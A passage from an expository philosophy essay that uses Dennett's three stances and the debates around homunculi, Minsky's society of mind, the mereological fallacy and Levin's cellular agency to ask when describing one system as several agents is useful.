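# Describing one system as many agents: Dennett's stances and when the description explains something

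## What are Dennett's three stances, and what does it mean to see one system as many agents?

In 1971 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) set out three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the thing's physical make-up, and someone taking the design stance predicts from what its parts are for. Someone taking the intentional stance attributes beliefs and goals to the thing and assumes that it acts rationally on them. People constantly take the intentional stance toward one another, and often toward animals and machines. They can also take it toward the parts of a single person or machine, and so see one system as several agents. An agent here is any system whose behaviour one can usefully predict from goals and information about its surroundings.

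At eleven at night, a woman sets her alarm for six. When it rings, she switches it off and sleeps until eight. We can describe her as a single agent whose preferences changed overnight. At eleven she preferred an early start to two more hours in bed, and at six she preferred the two hours. We can also describe her as two agents whose preferences stayed the same, a planner who wants her up at six and is in charge in the evening, and a sleeper who wants rest and is in charge at dawn. Both descriptions fit what happened. Both would still fit if she put the clock on the far side of the room the next night, because the planner has reason to hamper the sleeper, and a single agent who foresees her own change of heart has the same reason to hamper herself.

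A multi-agent description attributes one system's behaviour to several interacting agents inside it, called subagents. We can ask what such a description lets us predict, explain or change that a one-agent description does not. To answer that, we first need to say what it means to describe something as an agent, which Dennett tried to do with his stances.

### The chess computer from three stances

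Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, takes the position of someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

From the physical stance, the player would work out the move from this particular machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. She need not assume that the machine is in working order, so this is the only stance from which one can predict malfunctions, though Dennett makes an exception for machines designed to fail after a certain time. In principle, she could predict every move by tracing the energy of the input through the circuits until the machine typed its reply. Quantum effects would not spoil the calculation, because they cancel out in a digital machine unless somebody has built in a radium-driven randomiser. In practice there are far too many variables, so people take the physical stance toward computers only when a breakdown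 has one obvious cause, such as a missing plug or flood water in the cabinet. The stance is common elsewhere, and *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of a cook who takes it toward a pot left too long on the burner.

The design stance requires less knowledge, because the player can ignore what the machine's parts are made of. She must know how the machine is designed, including its program, and assume that every part does its job. She then follows the program's instructions through to the response. No single level of detail is the right one. One designer may divide the machine into strategy-generators and consequence-testers and another into transistors and switches, and each division supports its own predictions. Almost anyone can tell from an alarm clock's face when it will ring, whether a spring, a battery or sunlight drives it. But the prediction is worthless if the clock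 is filled with liquid helium, because the design stance covers only the behaviour that the design provides for. The stance has a worse weakness for chess, because by 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

The player can still take the intentional stance and predict the computer's move by asking what the best move would be. She assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal, so the computer will pick the most rational move open to it. To work out that move, she must decide what the computer's goals are (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and how it weighs them, what the rules allow, and what information it has. That information may include facts about her. If the computer has a record of her weakness for trading knights against bishops, for example, its best move may be a different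 one. She can make this prediction without opening the machine or reading the program.

A player who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer can usually predict its moves only rather coarsely. Dennett notes that a typical position offers a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them. The player can rule out the rest but often can't tell which of the remaining moves the computer will choose. The player may also have credited the computer with the wrong goals, or may be too weak to find the move that it finds. Anyone who plays a modern chess engine can be nearly certain that it will win and have very little idea how. The intentional stance also can't be used to predict blunders that come from a flaw in the design, just as the design stance can't be used to predict errors that come from a burnt-out circuit. Dennett calls predictions from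 the intentional stance precarious, and credits the program's designers for the fact that they come true often enough to be worth making.

The same person can use all three stances on the same machine without contradicting herself. Dennett suggests the intentional stance for someone playing against it, the design stance for someone redesigning it, and the physical stance for someone repairing it. The objection that the computer does not really have beliefs doesn't trouble him, because someone who prefers to speak of its information store and goal settings will make the same calculation and predict the same move.

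### How the intentional strategy works

Dennett gives the strategy as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given where it is and what it is for.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have.
4. Derive what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

*Intentional Systems* illustrates the intentional stance with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese at a hole on the right. If we treat the mouse as rational, we assume that it believes what it can see and has the desires a mouse ought to have given its needs, which here are to get the cheese and avoid the cat. We can then predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about maze experiments or this mouse's training. The prediction does require the mouse to reason from "there is a cat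 on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left" to not going left. If it could hold both beliefs and still do something utterly stupid, the beliefs would predict nothing.

The intentional stance depends mostly on what a system "ought" to believe and desire, and Dennett gives rules for working this out. The rule for beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People do not normally know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, although they could count, because it doesn't matter to them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar and that the stool is a yard away. Desires start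 from a familiar list (survival, food, comfort, absence of pain and a few others) and extend to whatever the system believes to be the best means to these. Speech allows much more specific ascriptions, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy, which no observer would attribute to a silent diner.

One begins by assuming that a person is perfectly rational and revises downward, but people are slow to revise. When someone defies a prediction, others first suppose that he did not hear, does not know English, or cares less about the matter than they had thought. They question his rationality only when such adjustments fail. In extreme cases, they may stop appealing to his beliefs and desires and fall back on a kind of design stance, predicting him from patterns of response they have seen in him before.

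Behaviour alone does not settle what a creature believes or wants, because we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together. A man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and he shows that he wants to stay dry only if he believes that the tree will shelter him. Dennett narrows the choice by considering the creature's evident needs and the regularities in its behaviour, and by assuming that natural selection has designed it well. He thinks that these suffice in the long run, but they plainly do not settle a single episode. The woman who switches off her alarm may have changed her wants, or may believe that it is Sunday, or may contain a separate agent that wants to sleep and has just taken control.

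### Stones, light switches and thermostats

The intentional stance is so flexible that it might seem to fit anything. Dennett illustrates this worry with the lectern in front of him. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But we learn nothing from this correct prediction, because whoever made it already knew the lectern would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

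*Agents as Intentional Systems*, a section of a 1994 survey of research on software agents, uses the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch. One can regard the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that people want current, and people tell it what they want by flicking it. Unlike the story about the lectern, this description correctly predicts something that varies. Shoham objects that it "does not buy us anything", since everybody understands the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description of what the switch does. Ascribing beliefs to a system can therefore be unhelpful even when it gives correct predictions, if a simpler description gives the same ones.

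In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, distinguishes legitimate ascriptions from useful ones. He calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A legitimate ascription can still be of hardly any use. McCarthy calls an ascription useful when it helps someone to understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or to repair or improve the machine.

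McCarthy's standard example is the thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. When it believes that the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a message to the furnace. It has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy insists that this description is legitimate, partly to provoke people who consider all such talk sloppy, but admits that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat. He does find one modest benefit, which is that the same three beliefs apply to thermostats that measure and represent temperature by many different mechanisms. Ascribing beliefs to a stone lacks even this benefit. When two ascriptions account for the same behaviour, McCarthy prefers the one with fewer beliefs, so he would ascribe none to an object that neither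 changes nor acts.

Dennett doubts that the thermostat's beliefs are about heat, because the same device would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other inputs and outputs. But engineers could give it a way to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography (so that it can expect cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December), and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to imagine the device doing any other work, and makes talk of its beliefs about this room and this boiler more definite. Dennett finds no point in this process at which real belief begins.

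Describing a program in terms of beliefs and goals also becomes more useful, and McCarthy argues that it can remain useful even to someone who has the program's full listing. That person may still not know the program's state at a given moment. A simulation of the program in its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about what the program does. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking for the lines that produced it. A difference between two programs may also be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe. McCarthy's example of a program that calls for this kind of description is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users.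 If a user complains that it will not run his job, the system may believe that he does not want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. Someone who knows surprisingly little about how the system works inside can check each possibility.

McCarthy thought Dennett had been too generous to chess programs, whose beliefs were almost always about particular positions and almost never about chess in general. No program of the time could represent the idea that Black has a backward pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it, and McCarthy blamed many of the programs' weaknesses on this. Both men were taking the intentional stance, but evidence can settle their disagreement, because a player who thinks the program understands backward pawns will expect moves that it doesn't make.

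### The Martian objection

McCarthy acknowledges that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs concern the limits of the person ascribing them. Dennett had written in 1971 that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is pragmatic, and neither right nor wrong in itself. Such remarks invite the charge that agency is a matter of the observer's convenience, since an engineer can explain a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and a more capable engineer might be able to explain human behavior the same way.

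Dennett reports an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars, and people are as simple to them as thermostats are to us. They see stockbrokers as collections of particles, and they know enough physics to work out days in advance what ink marks will appear beside "Closing Dow Jones Industrial Average". They don't take the intentional stance, or even the design stance, toward anybody. From their point of view there seem to be no believers on Earth, and if so, our being believers is not an objective fact.

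Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something that is there. Suppose the Martians watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. Indefinitely many other motions, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a pattern in what they are watching. Similarly, someone who does not realise that different devices could serve as spark plugs does not understand an internal combustion engine.

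Dennett adds a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after a great many calculations, including how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success with so little information must look like magic to the Martian. Dennett concedes a flaw in the story: by accepting the Earthling as an opponent, the Martian has already taken the intentional stance toward one human being. He uses this flaw to argue that creatures that observe, predict and communicate cannot help viewing themselves as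 intentional systems. The Martians must therefore at least have the concept, whether or not they apply it to us.

The reply concedes more than it first appears to, because in the story the Martians can predict any single event without loss. They miss which changes would have made a difference to the market and which would not. A defender of Nozick can answer that the Martians could compute these alternatives too, one by one. Dennett then has to rely on the fact that the list is endless and that physics alone would not pick out what its members have in common, which is that each is a way of ordering 500 shares. That seems a good answer, and it is enough for the position Dennett settles on in *True Believers*, where he admits that his earlier wording had encouraged the other reading. On that position, anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed if adopted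 is an objective fact. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) later tied the reality of such a pattern to whether it allows a shorter description of the data.

### Predicting, explaining and intervening

Shoham's complaint, McCarthy's criterion and the Martian story all concern whether a description is useful, which can mean at least three things. A description may let someone predict what a system will do, explain what it did by showing what the outcome depended on, or work out how to change what it does. A description that helps with one of these often helps with the others, but not always.

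Dennett predicts that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. The prediction assumes only that mathematicians are well enough designed to get the answer right and to want to. It would work equally well for any Martians we could talk to, so we can't learn from its success how a mathematician's brain multiplies. Dennett concludes that the success of an intentional prediction neither confirms nor refutes any particular picture of a system's inner design. So if someone predicts a person well by imagining two subagents in her, a planner and a sleeper, that success alone is no evidence that her brain contains two such parts.

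Nozick's Martians are in the opposite position because they predict perfectly but cannot say which features the broker's telephone call needed in order to move the market.

A description can guide a successful intervention without predicting or explaining what the system does. An electrician once told Dennett how he protected an underground water pump from lightning. Lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, he said, but sometimes it gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so the thing to do is to make a better path more obvious to it. The advice is sound, but it does not predict where any given bolt will go, and it is false as an explanation because lightning has no wants. Trappers similarly reason about what a fox knows and what it prefers to avoid, and there one is much more inclined to think that the reasoning describes something in the fox. Successful intervention is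 therefore weak evidence about what is inside the system, and anyone who claims that a multi-agent description is useful should say what it is useful for.

### Why the stances do not count agents

The three stances don't determine how many agents to posit. Dennett's procedure begins with deciding to treat "the object" as rational, so whoever uses it must already have chosen the object. One can apply it to a whole chess computer, or to a strategy-generator treated as wanting to find promising lines of play and a consequence-tester treated as wanting to reject bad ones. If the beliefs and desires are ascribed carefully, both descriptions will predict the same moves. Whether part of a mind can properly be treated as a rational agent is a separate question, but McCarthy saw no objection in principle. He held that behaviourists were wrong to dismiss as meaningless the old division of the mind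 into a will, an intellect and other interacting components, because these concepts might have precise definitions within a suitable approximate theory.

Dennett also does not suggest dividing the agent when a prediction fails. He advises adjusting the beliefs, then the goals, then the degree of rationality, and finally dropping to the design stance. Yet people are most tempted to divide an agent in the cases where this procedure breaks down. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, or to be deceiving herself, the intentional strategy gives no stable answer about what she believes, and Dennett thinks that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs she has. Describing her as two agents, each with a consistent set of beliefs, would restore an answer. McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription conflict here. He wants the beliefs ascribed to a machine to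 be as consistent as possible, which favours division, but he also wants them to be few, which favours leaving the agent whole. He does not say how to weigh the two criteria against each other.

The one-agent and two-agent accounts of the same woman may both describe something real. Dennett allows for this when he says that the objective presence of one pattern does not rule out the presence of another. There could then be no answer to how many agents she really contains, though there would still be an answer to which description is more useful for a given purpose.

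The heating in McCarthy's own house is an example of a system that was more useful to describe as several agents than as one. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to their areas, and another thermostat told the furnace to keep the water hot. One day it was too hot upstairs. Someone who treats the heating as a single agent that wants the house comfortable can say only that it has failed to get what it wants. McCarthy instead asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was the case, and the actual cause was that another controller had tried to turn off the water but could not because a valve was stuck. Dividing the system into agents helped because the controllers had separate sensors and outputs, so each hypothesis called for a different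 check. But an engineer with a plan of the pipes would have made the same checks from the design stance, without mentioning beliefs. The example therefore shows an advantage over the one-agent description, but not over a plain account of the parts and what they are for.

Nobody yet has a detailed plan of how a mind works inside, so most of the evidence for subagents has to come from behaviour. Dennett imagined a relevant experiment in an argument against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. A mouse is trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. During training, a description of its bodily movements and a description of its goals agree on every trial. The bar is then moved an inch farther away, so that four steps no longer reach it. If the mouse learned a fixed set of movements, it will jab its nose into empty air, but if it is after the food, it will take a fifth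 step. For subagents, a discriminating prediction is one that the multi-agent description makes and its best one-agent rival does not. Moving the woman's alarm clock across the room did not produce one, so anyone who says she contains a planner and a sleeper still needs a change of circumstances in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour.

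## Can a part of a mind be an agent?

The woman with the alarm clock can contain a planner and a sleeper only if a part of a mind can want and know things. Philosophers have long had a reason to doubt that attributing wants and knowledge to parts explains anything. Suppose we say a person sees a tree because an image of it forms in her brain and an inner viewer looks at the image. We then have to explain how the inner viewer sees. If we give it its own image and viewer, we have to explain how the second viewer sees, and so on. The inner viewer is a homunculus (Latin for "little man"), a part of a mind to which someone attributes some of the abilities of a whole mind.

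### The regress and how to stop it

Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, states the regress as an argument that psychology is impossible. To explain complicated human behaviour, psychologists have to posit internal representations, such as images, maps or hypotheses. But nothing is a representation by itself. A map is useful only to a reader who understands it and has beliefs and goals. So psychology needs an inner reader, or homunculus, which makes its explanations circular or leads to an infinite regress. Dennett calls this Hume's Problem, because the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume tried to manage without the reader. Hume supposed that one idea brings about the next by association, with nobody supervising the process, but Dennett thinks this could never have worked.

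Dennett's own answer is that homunculi are a problem only when they have all the talents they are supposed to explain. He takes his method from the artificial intelligence research of the time. A designer who wants a program to answer questions about baseball first describes the whole program as something that understands questions. She then draws a flow chart of investigators, librarians and accountants, in which each box specifies a job but not how to do it. Dennett regards each box as an intentional system with its own specialised beliefs and desires. The designer replaces each box with another flow chart of smaller and more stupid homunculi, and continues until the remaining ones only have to answer yes or no, or pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so she has then "discharged" the homunculi. Dennett compares the procedure to taking out a loan of intelligence, which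 is fully repaid if the program runs.

Dennett explains that stupid parts can use representations because earlier processing makes those representations easier to use. The raw pattern of light on the retina at one instant would need a very sophisticated interpreter. If simpler parts have first found the edges and shapes in it, the next part can be much less clever. That part is also less versatile, since a part that can use only one kind of message can do only one kind of job.

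This reply shows that an explanation can posit homunculi without being empty, but not that human minds contain homunculi. Dennett warns against concluding that the categories of artificial intelligence are psychologically real just because they provide the only known solution to Hume's Problem, since there may be other solutions.

### Recognising a face

The philosopher William Lycan turned this strategy into a general theory of mind called homuncular functionalism. *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes Lycan's example of a device that recognises faces. Lycan invented the details and does not claim that brains work this way.

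The face recogniser, at the top level, receives a view of somebody's face and says the person's name. One level down, it consists of five parts. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in left profile, in right profile or facing forward, and tells an analyser, which codes the relevant features accordingly. A librarian compares the code with the records in memory and, if one matches, reads that record's identification tag. The librarian passes the tag to a public relations officer, who instructs a motor subroutine to pronounce the name.

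At the third level, the analyser might consist of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which codes each square in binary. The scanner consists of a light meter and a component that outputs 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is. The light meter works because it contains photosensitive chemicals.

Describing the librarian in terms of beliefs and goals helps explain its behavior. If the viewpoint locator wrongly reports a left profile, the librarian will search for the wrong thing, and we can explain its failure as the result of a false belief. We could also say that the scanner believes a square is dark and wants to report it, but we would learn no more than if we said that it reports 1 when the light falls below some threshold. The chemicals don't want anything. Lycan holds that descriptions in terms of purpose apply in degrees, and less so at lower levels, so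 he does not need a level at which purposes suddenly stop.

Lycan also holds that these levels belong to the same hierarchy in which cells consist of molecules and molecules consist of atoms. Johnson objects that this confuses containment, as when a cell contains molecules, with redescription, as when "carrier of hereditary information", "gene" and "segment of DNA" all describe one thing. Johnson argues that psychological capacities are a case of redescription, because they can't be anything except neurons and their activities. A theorist can keep dividing a capacity into simpler ones, but to connect them to the brain she must take a different kind of step and identify the physical parts that carry them out. Johnson seems right, and this matters for counting agents. A flow chart that includes a librarian doesn't show that any one piece of the brain is the librarian, because the same neurons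 might also do some of the analyser's work.

The demand that parts be simpler than the whole also seems to rule out the planner and the sleeper. The planner understands alarm clocks and can foresee what the sleeper will do, so it is hardly simpler than the woman. Carrie Figdor rejects the demand in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*. She points out that scientists often attribute the same capacity to a whole and to its parts, and nobody objects. For example, a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. This explanation is incomplete, since it leaves out what vibrating is, but it isn't circular.

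Whether a clever homunculus is a problem therefore depends on the question. Saying that the woman contains a sleeper who wants to stay in bed doesn't help explain how anybody can want anything. But it could help explain why she set an alarm and then disabled it, even if the sleeper is as clever as she is, because there we may take wanting for granted.

### Minsky's society of mind

In *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1986) describes a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder is in control, but the task is too complicated for any single agent, so Builder calls on others, including Add, which puts one more block on top. Add also needs other agents to find a block, get hold of it and put it in place. See must recognise blocks in poor light and when they are partly hidden. Move must guide the hand without hitting the tower or the child's face. Find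 must not choose a block that is holding the tower up, so Minsky thinks it needs some grasp of how the scene bears on its task.

Minsky follows the same rule as Dennett and Lycan. None of his agents may itself be intelligent, or the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. Whenever an agent has to do something complicated, he replaces it with a society of agents that do simpler things.

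Minsky uses two words, "agency" and "agent", because Builder can be described in two ways. Someone who watches Builder from outside, without knowing how it works, would say that it knows how to build towers, and Minsky calls it an agency when it is described this way. He calls it an agent when it is described from inside, as only a few switches that turn one another on and off, because that description doesn't credit it with any knowledge. His other example is a steering wheel. A driver treats it as an agency that changes the car's direction. If the steering fails, a mechanic does better to treat the wheel as one agent among several, turning a shaft that turns a gear.

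Minsky's word "agent" means much less than Dennett's. Minsky's lowest agents have neither beliefs nor goals, and we predict them from the design stance, as we would a switch or a shaft. His "agency" is closer to what Dennett would call an agent, although a steering wheel, which Minsky counts as an agency, would hardly qualify. Citing *The Society of Mind* as support for the view that people consist of many agents can therefore mislead, because the claim that a mind has many simple parts is far less controversial than the claim that some of those parts have goals.

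Minsky's principle of noncompromise, quoted in Manushaqe Muco's (2015) lecture slides on the book, describes what happens when parts compete. The longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, and if the conflict is not settled soon, other agents will take control. Suppose that Builder starts to add a block, another agent starts to knock the tower down, and both work under an agent in charge of play. According to the principle, they will not compromise by building half a tower. If they stay deadlocked, the play agent will lose control, and the child may go off to eat.

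A one-agent description does not seem to make this prediction. A single agent who likes building and smashing equally, and likes both more than eating, should pick either one and start. But a defender of the one-agent description can reply that hesitating is tiresome and that eating becomes more attractive the longer the child hesitates. To decide between the two descriptions, an experimenter would have to prolong the conflict without making the child any more bored or hungry.

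### The mereological fallacy

Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, think that all this rests on a mistake made before any experiment begins. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they defend a charge from their book of three years earlier, that neuroscientists commit the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). The fallacy is to ascribe to a part something that one can intelligibly ascribe only to the whole. They argue that a person thinks, sees and decides but her brain does not, just as an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They trace the point back to Aristotle, who wrote that it is better to say that a man pities or learns with his soul than that his soul does so.

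Bennett and Hacker's argument rests on the meaning of words such as "believe". We learn to use these words by learning what behaviour shows that somebody believes something. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it, we can say that she thinks it is there. Her brain can't walk to the sofa, look under it or seem puzzled when there is no cat. Bennett and Hacker conclude that it is senseless, rather than false, to say that part of her brain believes that the cat is under the sofa. They allow that parts can have some psychological attributes, since a leg can hurt.

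In his reply, *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), Dennett concedes that no part of a brain has fully fledged beliefs, but he holds that beliefs come in diminished versions. In a passage Bennett and Hacker quote, he says that a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she has much idea of what doctors are, and that part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. He considers it an empirical fact that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and he thinks the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. He also says the intentional stance helps scientists divide complex phenomena into more manageable parts and find hypotheses to test.

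Bennett and Hacker deny that the child is a fair comparison. She meets some of the normal criteria for the belief, because she says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when asked where the doctor is, while a part of a brain meets none of them. If likeness alone were enough, they add, the brain would also be "sort of" an ocean, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They also ask whether a half-belief would give part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

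That last question is harder for Dennett. The intentional stance predicts behaviour only because beliefs and desires combine to make some actions rational. If half-beliefs don't combine in this way, attributing them predicts nothing. The best answer available to him is that they may combine within a narrow range. Lycan's librarian sort of believes that it has a left profile and sort of wants a match, so it should search the left profiles. Researchers can investigate whether a given part of a brain behaves like that, and the answer may differ between parts.

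Bennett and Hacker disagree with Dennett less than they seem to about whether scientists may describe parts of the brain this way. They say that scientists are free to introduce new concepts, and that we could agree to call a brain conscious whenever the person is, but they see no point in it. In their view, saying that the hippocampus "sort of remembers" explains nothing, and no well-confirmed theory in neuroscience has come from such talk. Dennett thinks it has already proved useful. They would have to settle this by looking at particular research rather than by arguing about what "believe" means.

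Figdor disagrees with both sides. She argues that scientists who ascribe a psychological capacity to neurons may mean exactly what they mean when they ascribe it to people. Her example is a mathematical model of learning that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published in 1981. They developed it from data on animals, described anything that fits it as anticipating and predicting, and suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons. Twenty years later, other researchers used it to simulate the activity of real neurons. We can use equations to determine whether an atomic nucleus rotates in the same sense as a ballerina, and Figdor thinks we can use models like this one to determine whether neurons predict or decide in the same sense as people. Bennett and Hacker could accept the equations and still deny that fitting them is enough to count as making a prediction. But anyone who only wants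 to know what the neurons will do next can use the model without settling that question.

The charge is also weaker against a planner and a sleeper than against a region of the brain. Each uses the woman's whole body when in charge, so the planner does set alarms and the sleeper does reach for the button. Bennett and Hacker would say that the woman does these things herself. That is true, but the behaviour they require is present, and the remaining question is how many sets of goals one needs to make sense of it.

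### Parts with functions and parts with goals

One can also divide a mind into parts without assuming that any of them wants anything. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay Owen Cotton-Barratt posted in 2024, considers how people might build AI systems from separate components, though its examples are mostly human. It lists four features we generally expect of an agent. Someone who makes tea has a goal (a cup of tea), situational awareness (she knows where the kettle is), planning capacity (she can work out that she should go downstairs and put it on) and implementation capacity (she has hands and legs).

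These features often come from different people or systems. A person who consults a coach keeps her own goals and her own knowledge of her situation, and gets only the planning from the coach. An employee who builds a website to a brief plans the details himself but takes the goal from his employer. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies nearly everything except the goal, which is to do what the patient would have wanted. Google Maps can plan a route without having the goal of getting anyone to the destination.

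We can therefore divide the woman with the alarm clock in two ways. If we divide her by function, she has a capacity for planning, a memory, and a process of evaluation that ranks two more hours in bed higher at dawn than it did the night before. None of these has a goal of its own. If we divide her into agents, the planner and the sleeper each have a goal, and both use her memory, her ability to plan and her hands. They can share almost everything else, but if they also shared their goals, there would be no reason to count them as two agents.

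We can test whether a part of a mind has a goal of its own by giving it a different goal to work for. People can work out how they would break into their own house without wanting to burgle it, which suggests that human planning will serve goals that the planner does not have. *Decomposing Agency* contrasts this with an adviser whose ulterior motives distort the plans. A distortion can also come from a limit on the plans someone will offer, rather than an outcome they are trying to bring about, as with a friend who would never suggest breaking the law. But if a friend's advice about jobs, holidays and marriage always keeps you in the same town as him, it is reasonable to suspect that he has a goal. The same test could in principle be applied to a part of a mind, if someone can vary the tasks that the rest of the mind gives it.

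Dennett later came to think that some parts of the brain have goals because they have needs. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he regretted having compared the mind to a committee, which suggested an orderly bureaucracy. A computer's circuits get their electricity however well they do their jobs, so nothing is at stake for them. Neurons, he now believed, must compete for energy and raw materials by becoming influential in their networks. He concluded that he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. This is a conjecture, and it fits poorly with Lycan's view that purposes fade at lower levels, but it suggests where a part might get a goal that the whole did not give it. Needs can't be a requirement for being an agent in Dennett's sense, though, because a chess computer has none and we still predict its moves from its goals.

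A part has a function if it does something for the whole, as a heart does when it pumps blood. To count as a subagent, it must also have a goal that we can state without mentioning what the whole wants, and it must use information to pursue that goal, taking another route if the usual one is blocked. It should keep pursuing the goal even when this frustrates the goals of other parts. We must also be able to predict its behaviour better by treating it as an agent than by describing its mechanism. The light meter in Lycan's face recogniser clearly does not qualify. The librarian uses information, but it does not qualify either, because its only goal is the one that the face recogniser needs it to have.

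The part of the woman that wants to sleep might count as an agent. If she only hits a button on a clock within reach, habit could explain it. If the clock is across the room and she gets up, unplugs it and thinks of an excuse for missing her first meeting, she is pursuing sleep by whatever means she can find. But a single agent who had come to prefer sleep would do the same, so her resourcefulness is evidence of a goal but doesn't show whether the goal belongs to a part of her or to all of her.

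## Why treat cells, bodies and organisations as agents?

Bodies and organisations are easier to investigate than the woman with the alarm clock, because we can examine their parts separately. A biologist can cut a flatworm in two and see what each half does, and anyone can ask each judge on a court what they think. Some writers call the intentional stance an "agential stance" when it is taken toward cells, organs or groups, though they use the phrase in different ways.

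### Cells with agendas

In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), the developmental biologist Michael Levin and Dennett argue for treating cells as agents. They observe that biologists happily say what the parts of a cell are for without thinking that this commits them to crediting cells with purposes. Levin and Dennett propose to treat a cell as an agent with an agenda, because it takes in information about its surroundings and then moves, releases a signal or sticks to a neighbour. They don't think cells understand much, and compare them to idiot savants.

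Levin and Dennett's argument is mainly practical. To grow a replacement organ, they would look for signals that get cells to build it using abilities the cells already have. They expect that trying to control every cell, or to work out which gene edits would produce the right shape, would fail. They complain that biologists who treat cells as "dumb bricks" have limited what they can do.

On Levin's test, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end by a different route when something disturbs it. The test goes back to the psychologist William James, who in 1890 contrasted Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight toward a magnet, and if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or goes round it.

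Goals also differ in reach. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the region of space and time that a living thing can measure and try to change. The region stretches into the past as far as the creature's memory and into the future as far as it can anticipate. A tick's is very small, whereas a person can plant an oak for her grandchildren. Levin thinks that cells which exchange signals can together pursue goals too large for any one of them. A single cell can regulate its own chemistry, but it can't detect on its own whether a leg has the right number of toes. Yet when a salamander loses a leg, its cells grow a new one of the right shape and then stop.

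Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) grades agency along an "axis of persuadability", according to what it takes to change a system's behaviour. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires rebuilding it, whereas a thermostat needs only a new set point, a dog can be trained, and a person can be persuaded by an argument. Levin wants researchers to find a system's place on this axis by testing which kind of control works best. Dennett used the intentional stance to predict what a chess computer would do, and Levin has adapted it to control living tissue.

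### Worms and tadpoles

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment, including the brain. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Levin fed worms liver in dishes with a rough patch until they lost their fear of the patch and crossed it eagerly. He trained other worms in smooth dishes. He then cut the heads off all of them and waited two weeks for the tails to grow new ones. When he put the regrown worms into rough dishes with liver in the middle, the worms trained in rough dishes learned to go for the food more quickly than those trained in smooth dishes, which were reluctant to move.

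Surprisingly, something outside the original brain must have preserved an effect of the training. This supports part of Levin's case, since an agent has to use information. But the result concerns memory, and a tail could store a trace of past feeding without wanting anything. The worms also only learned faster, which is weaker evidence than crossing the rough floor at once would have been.

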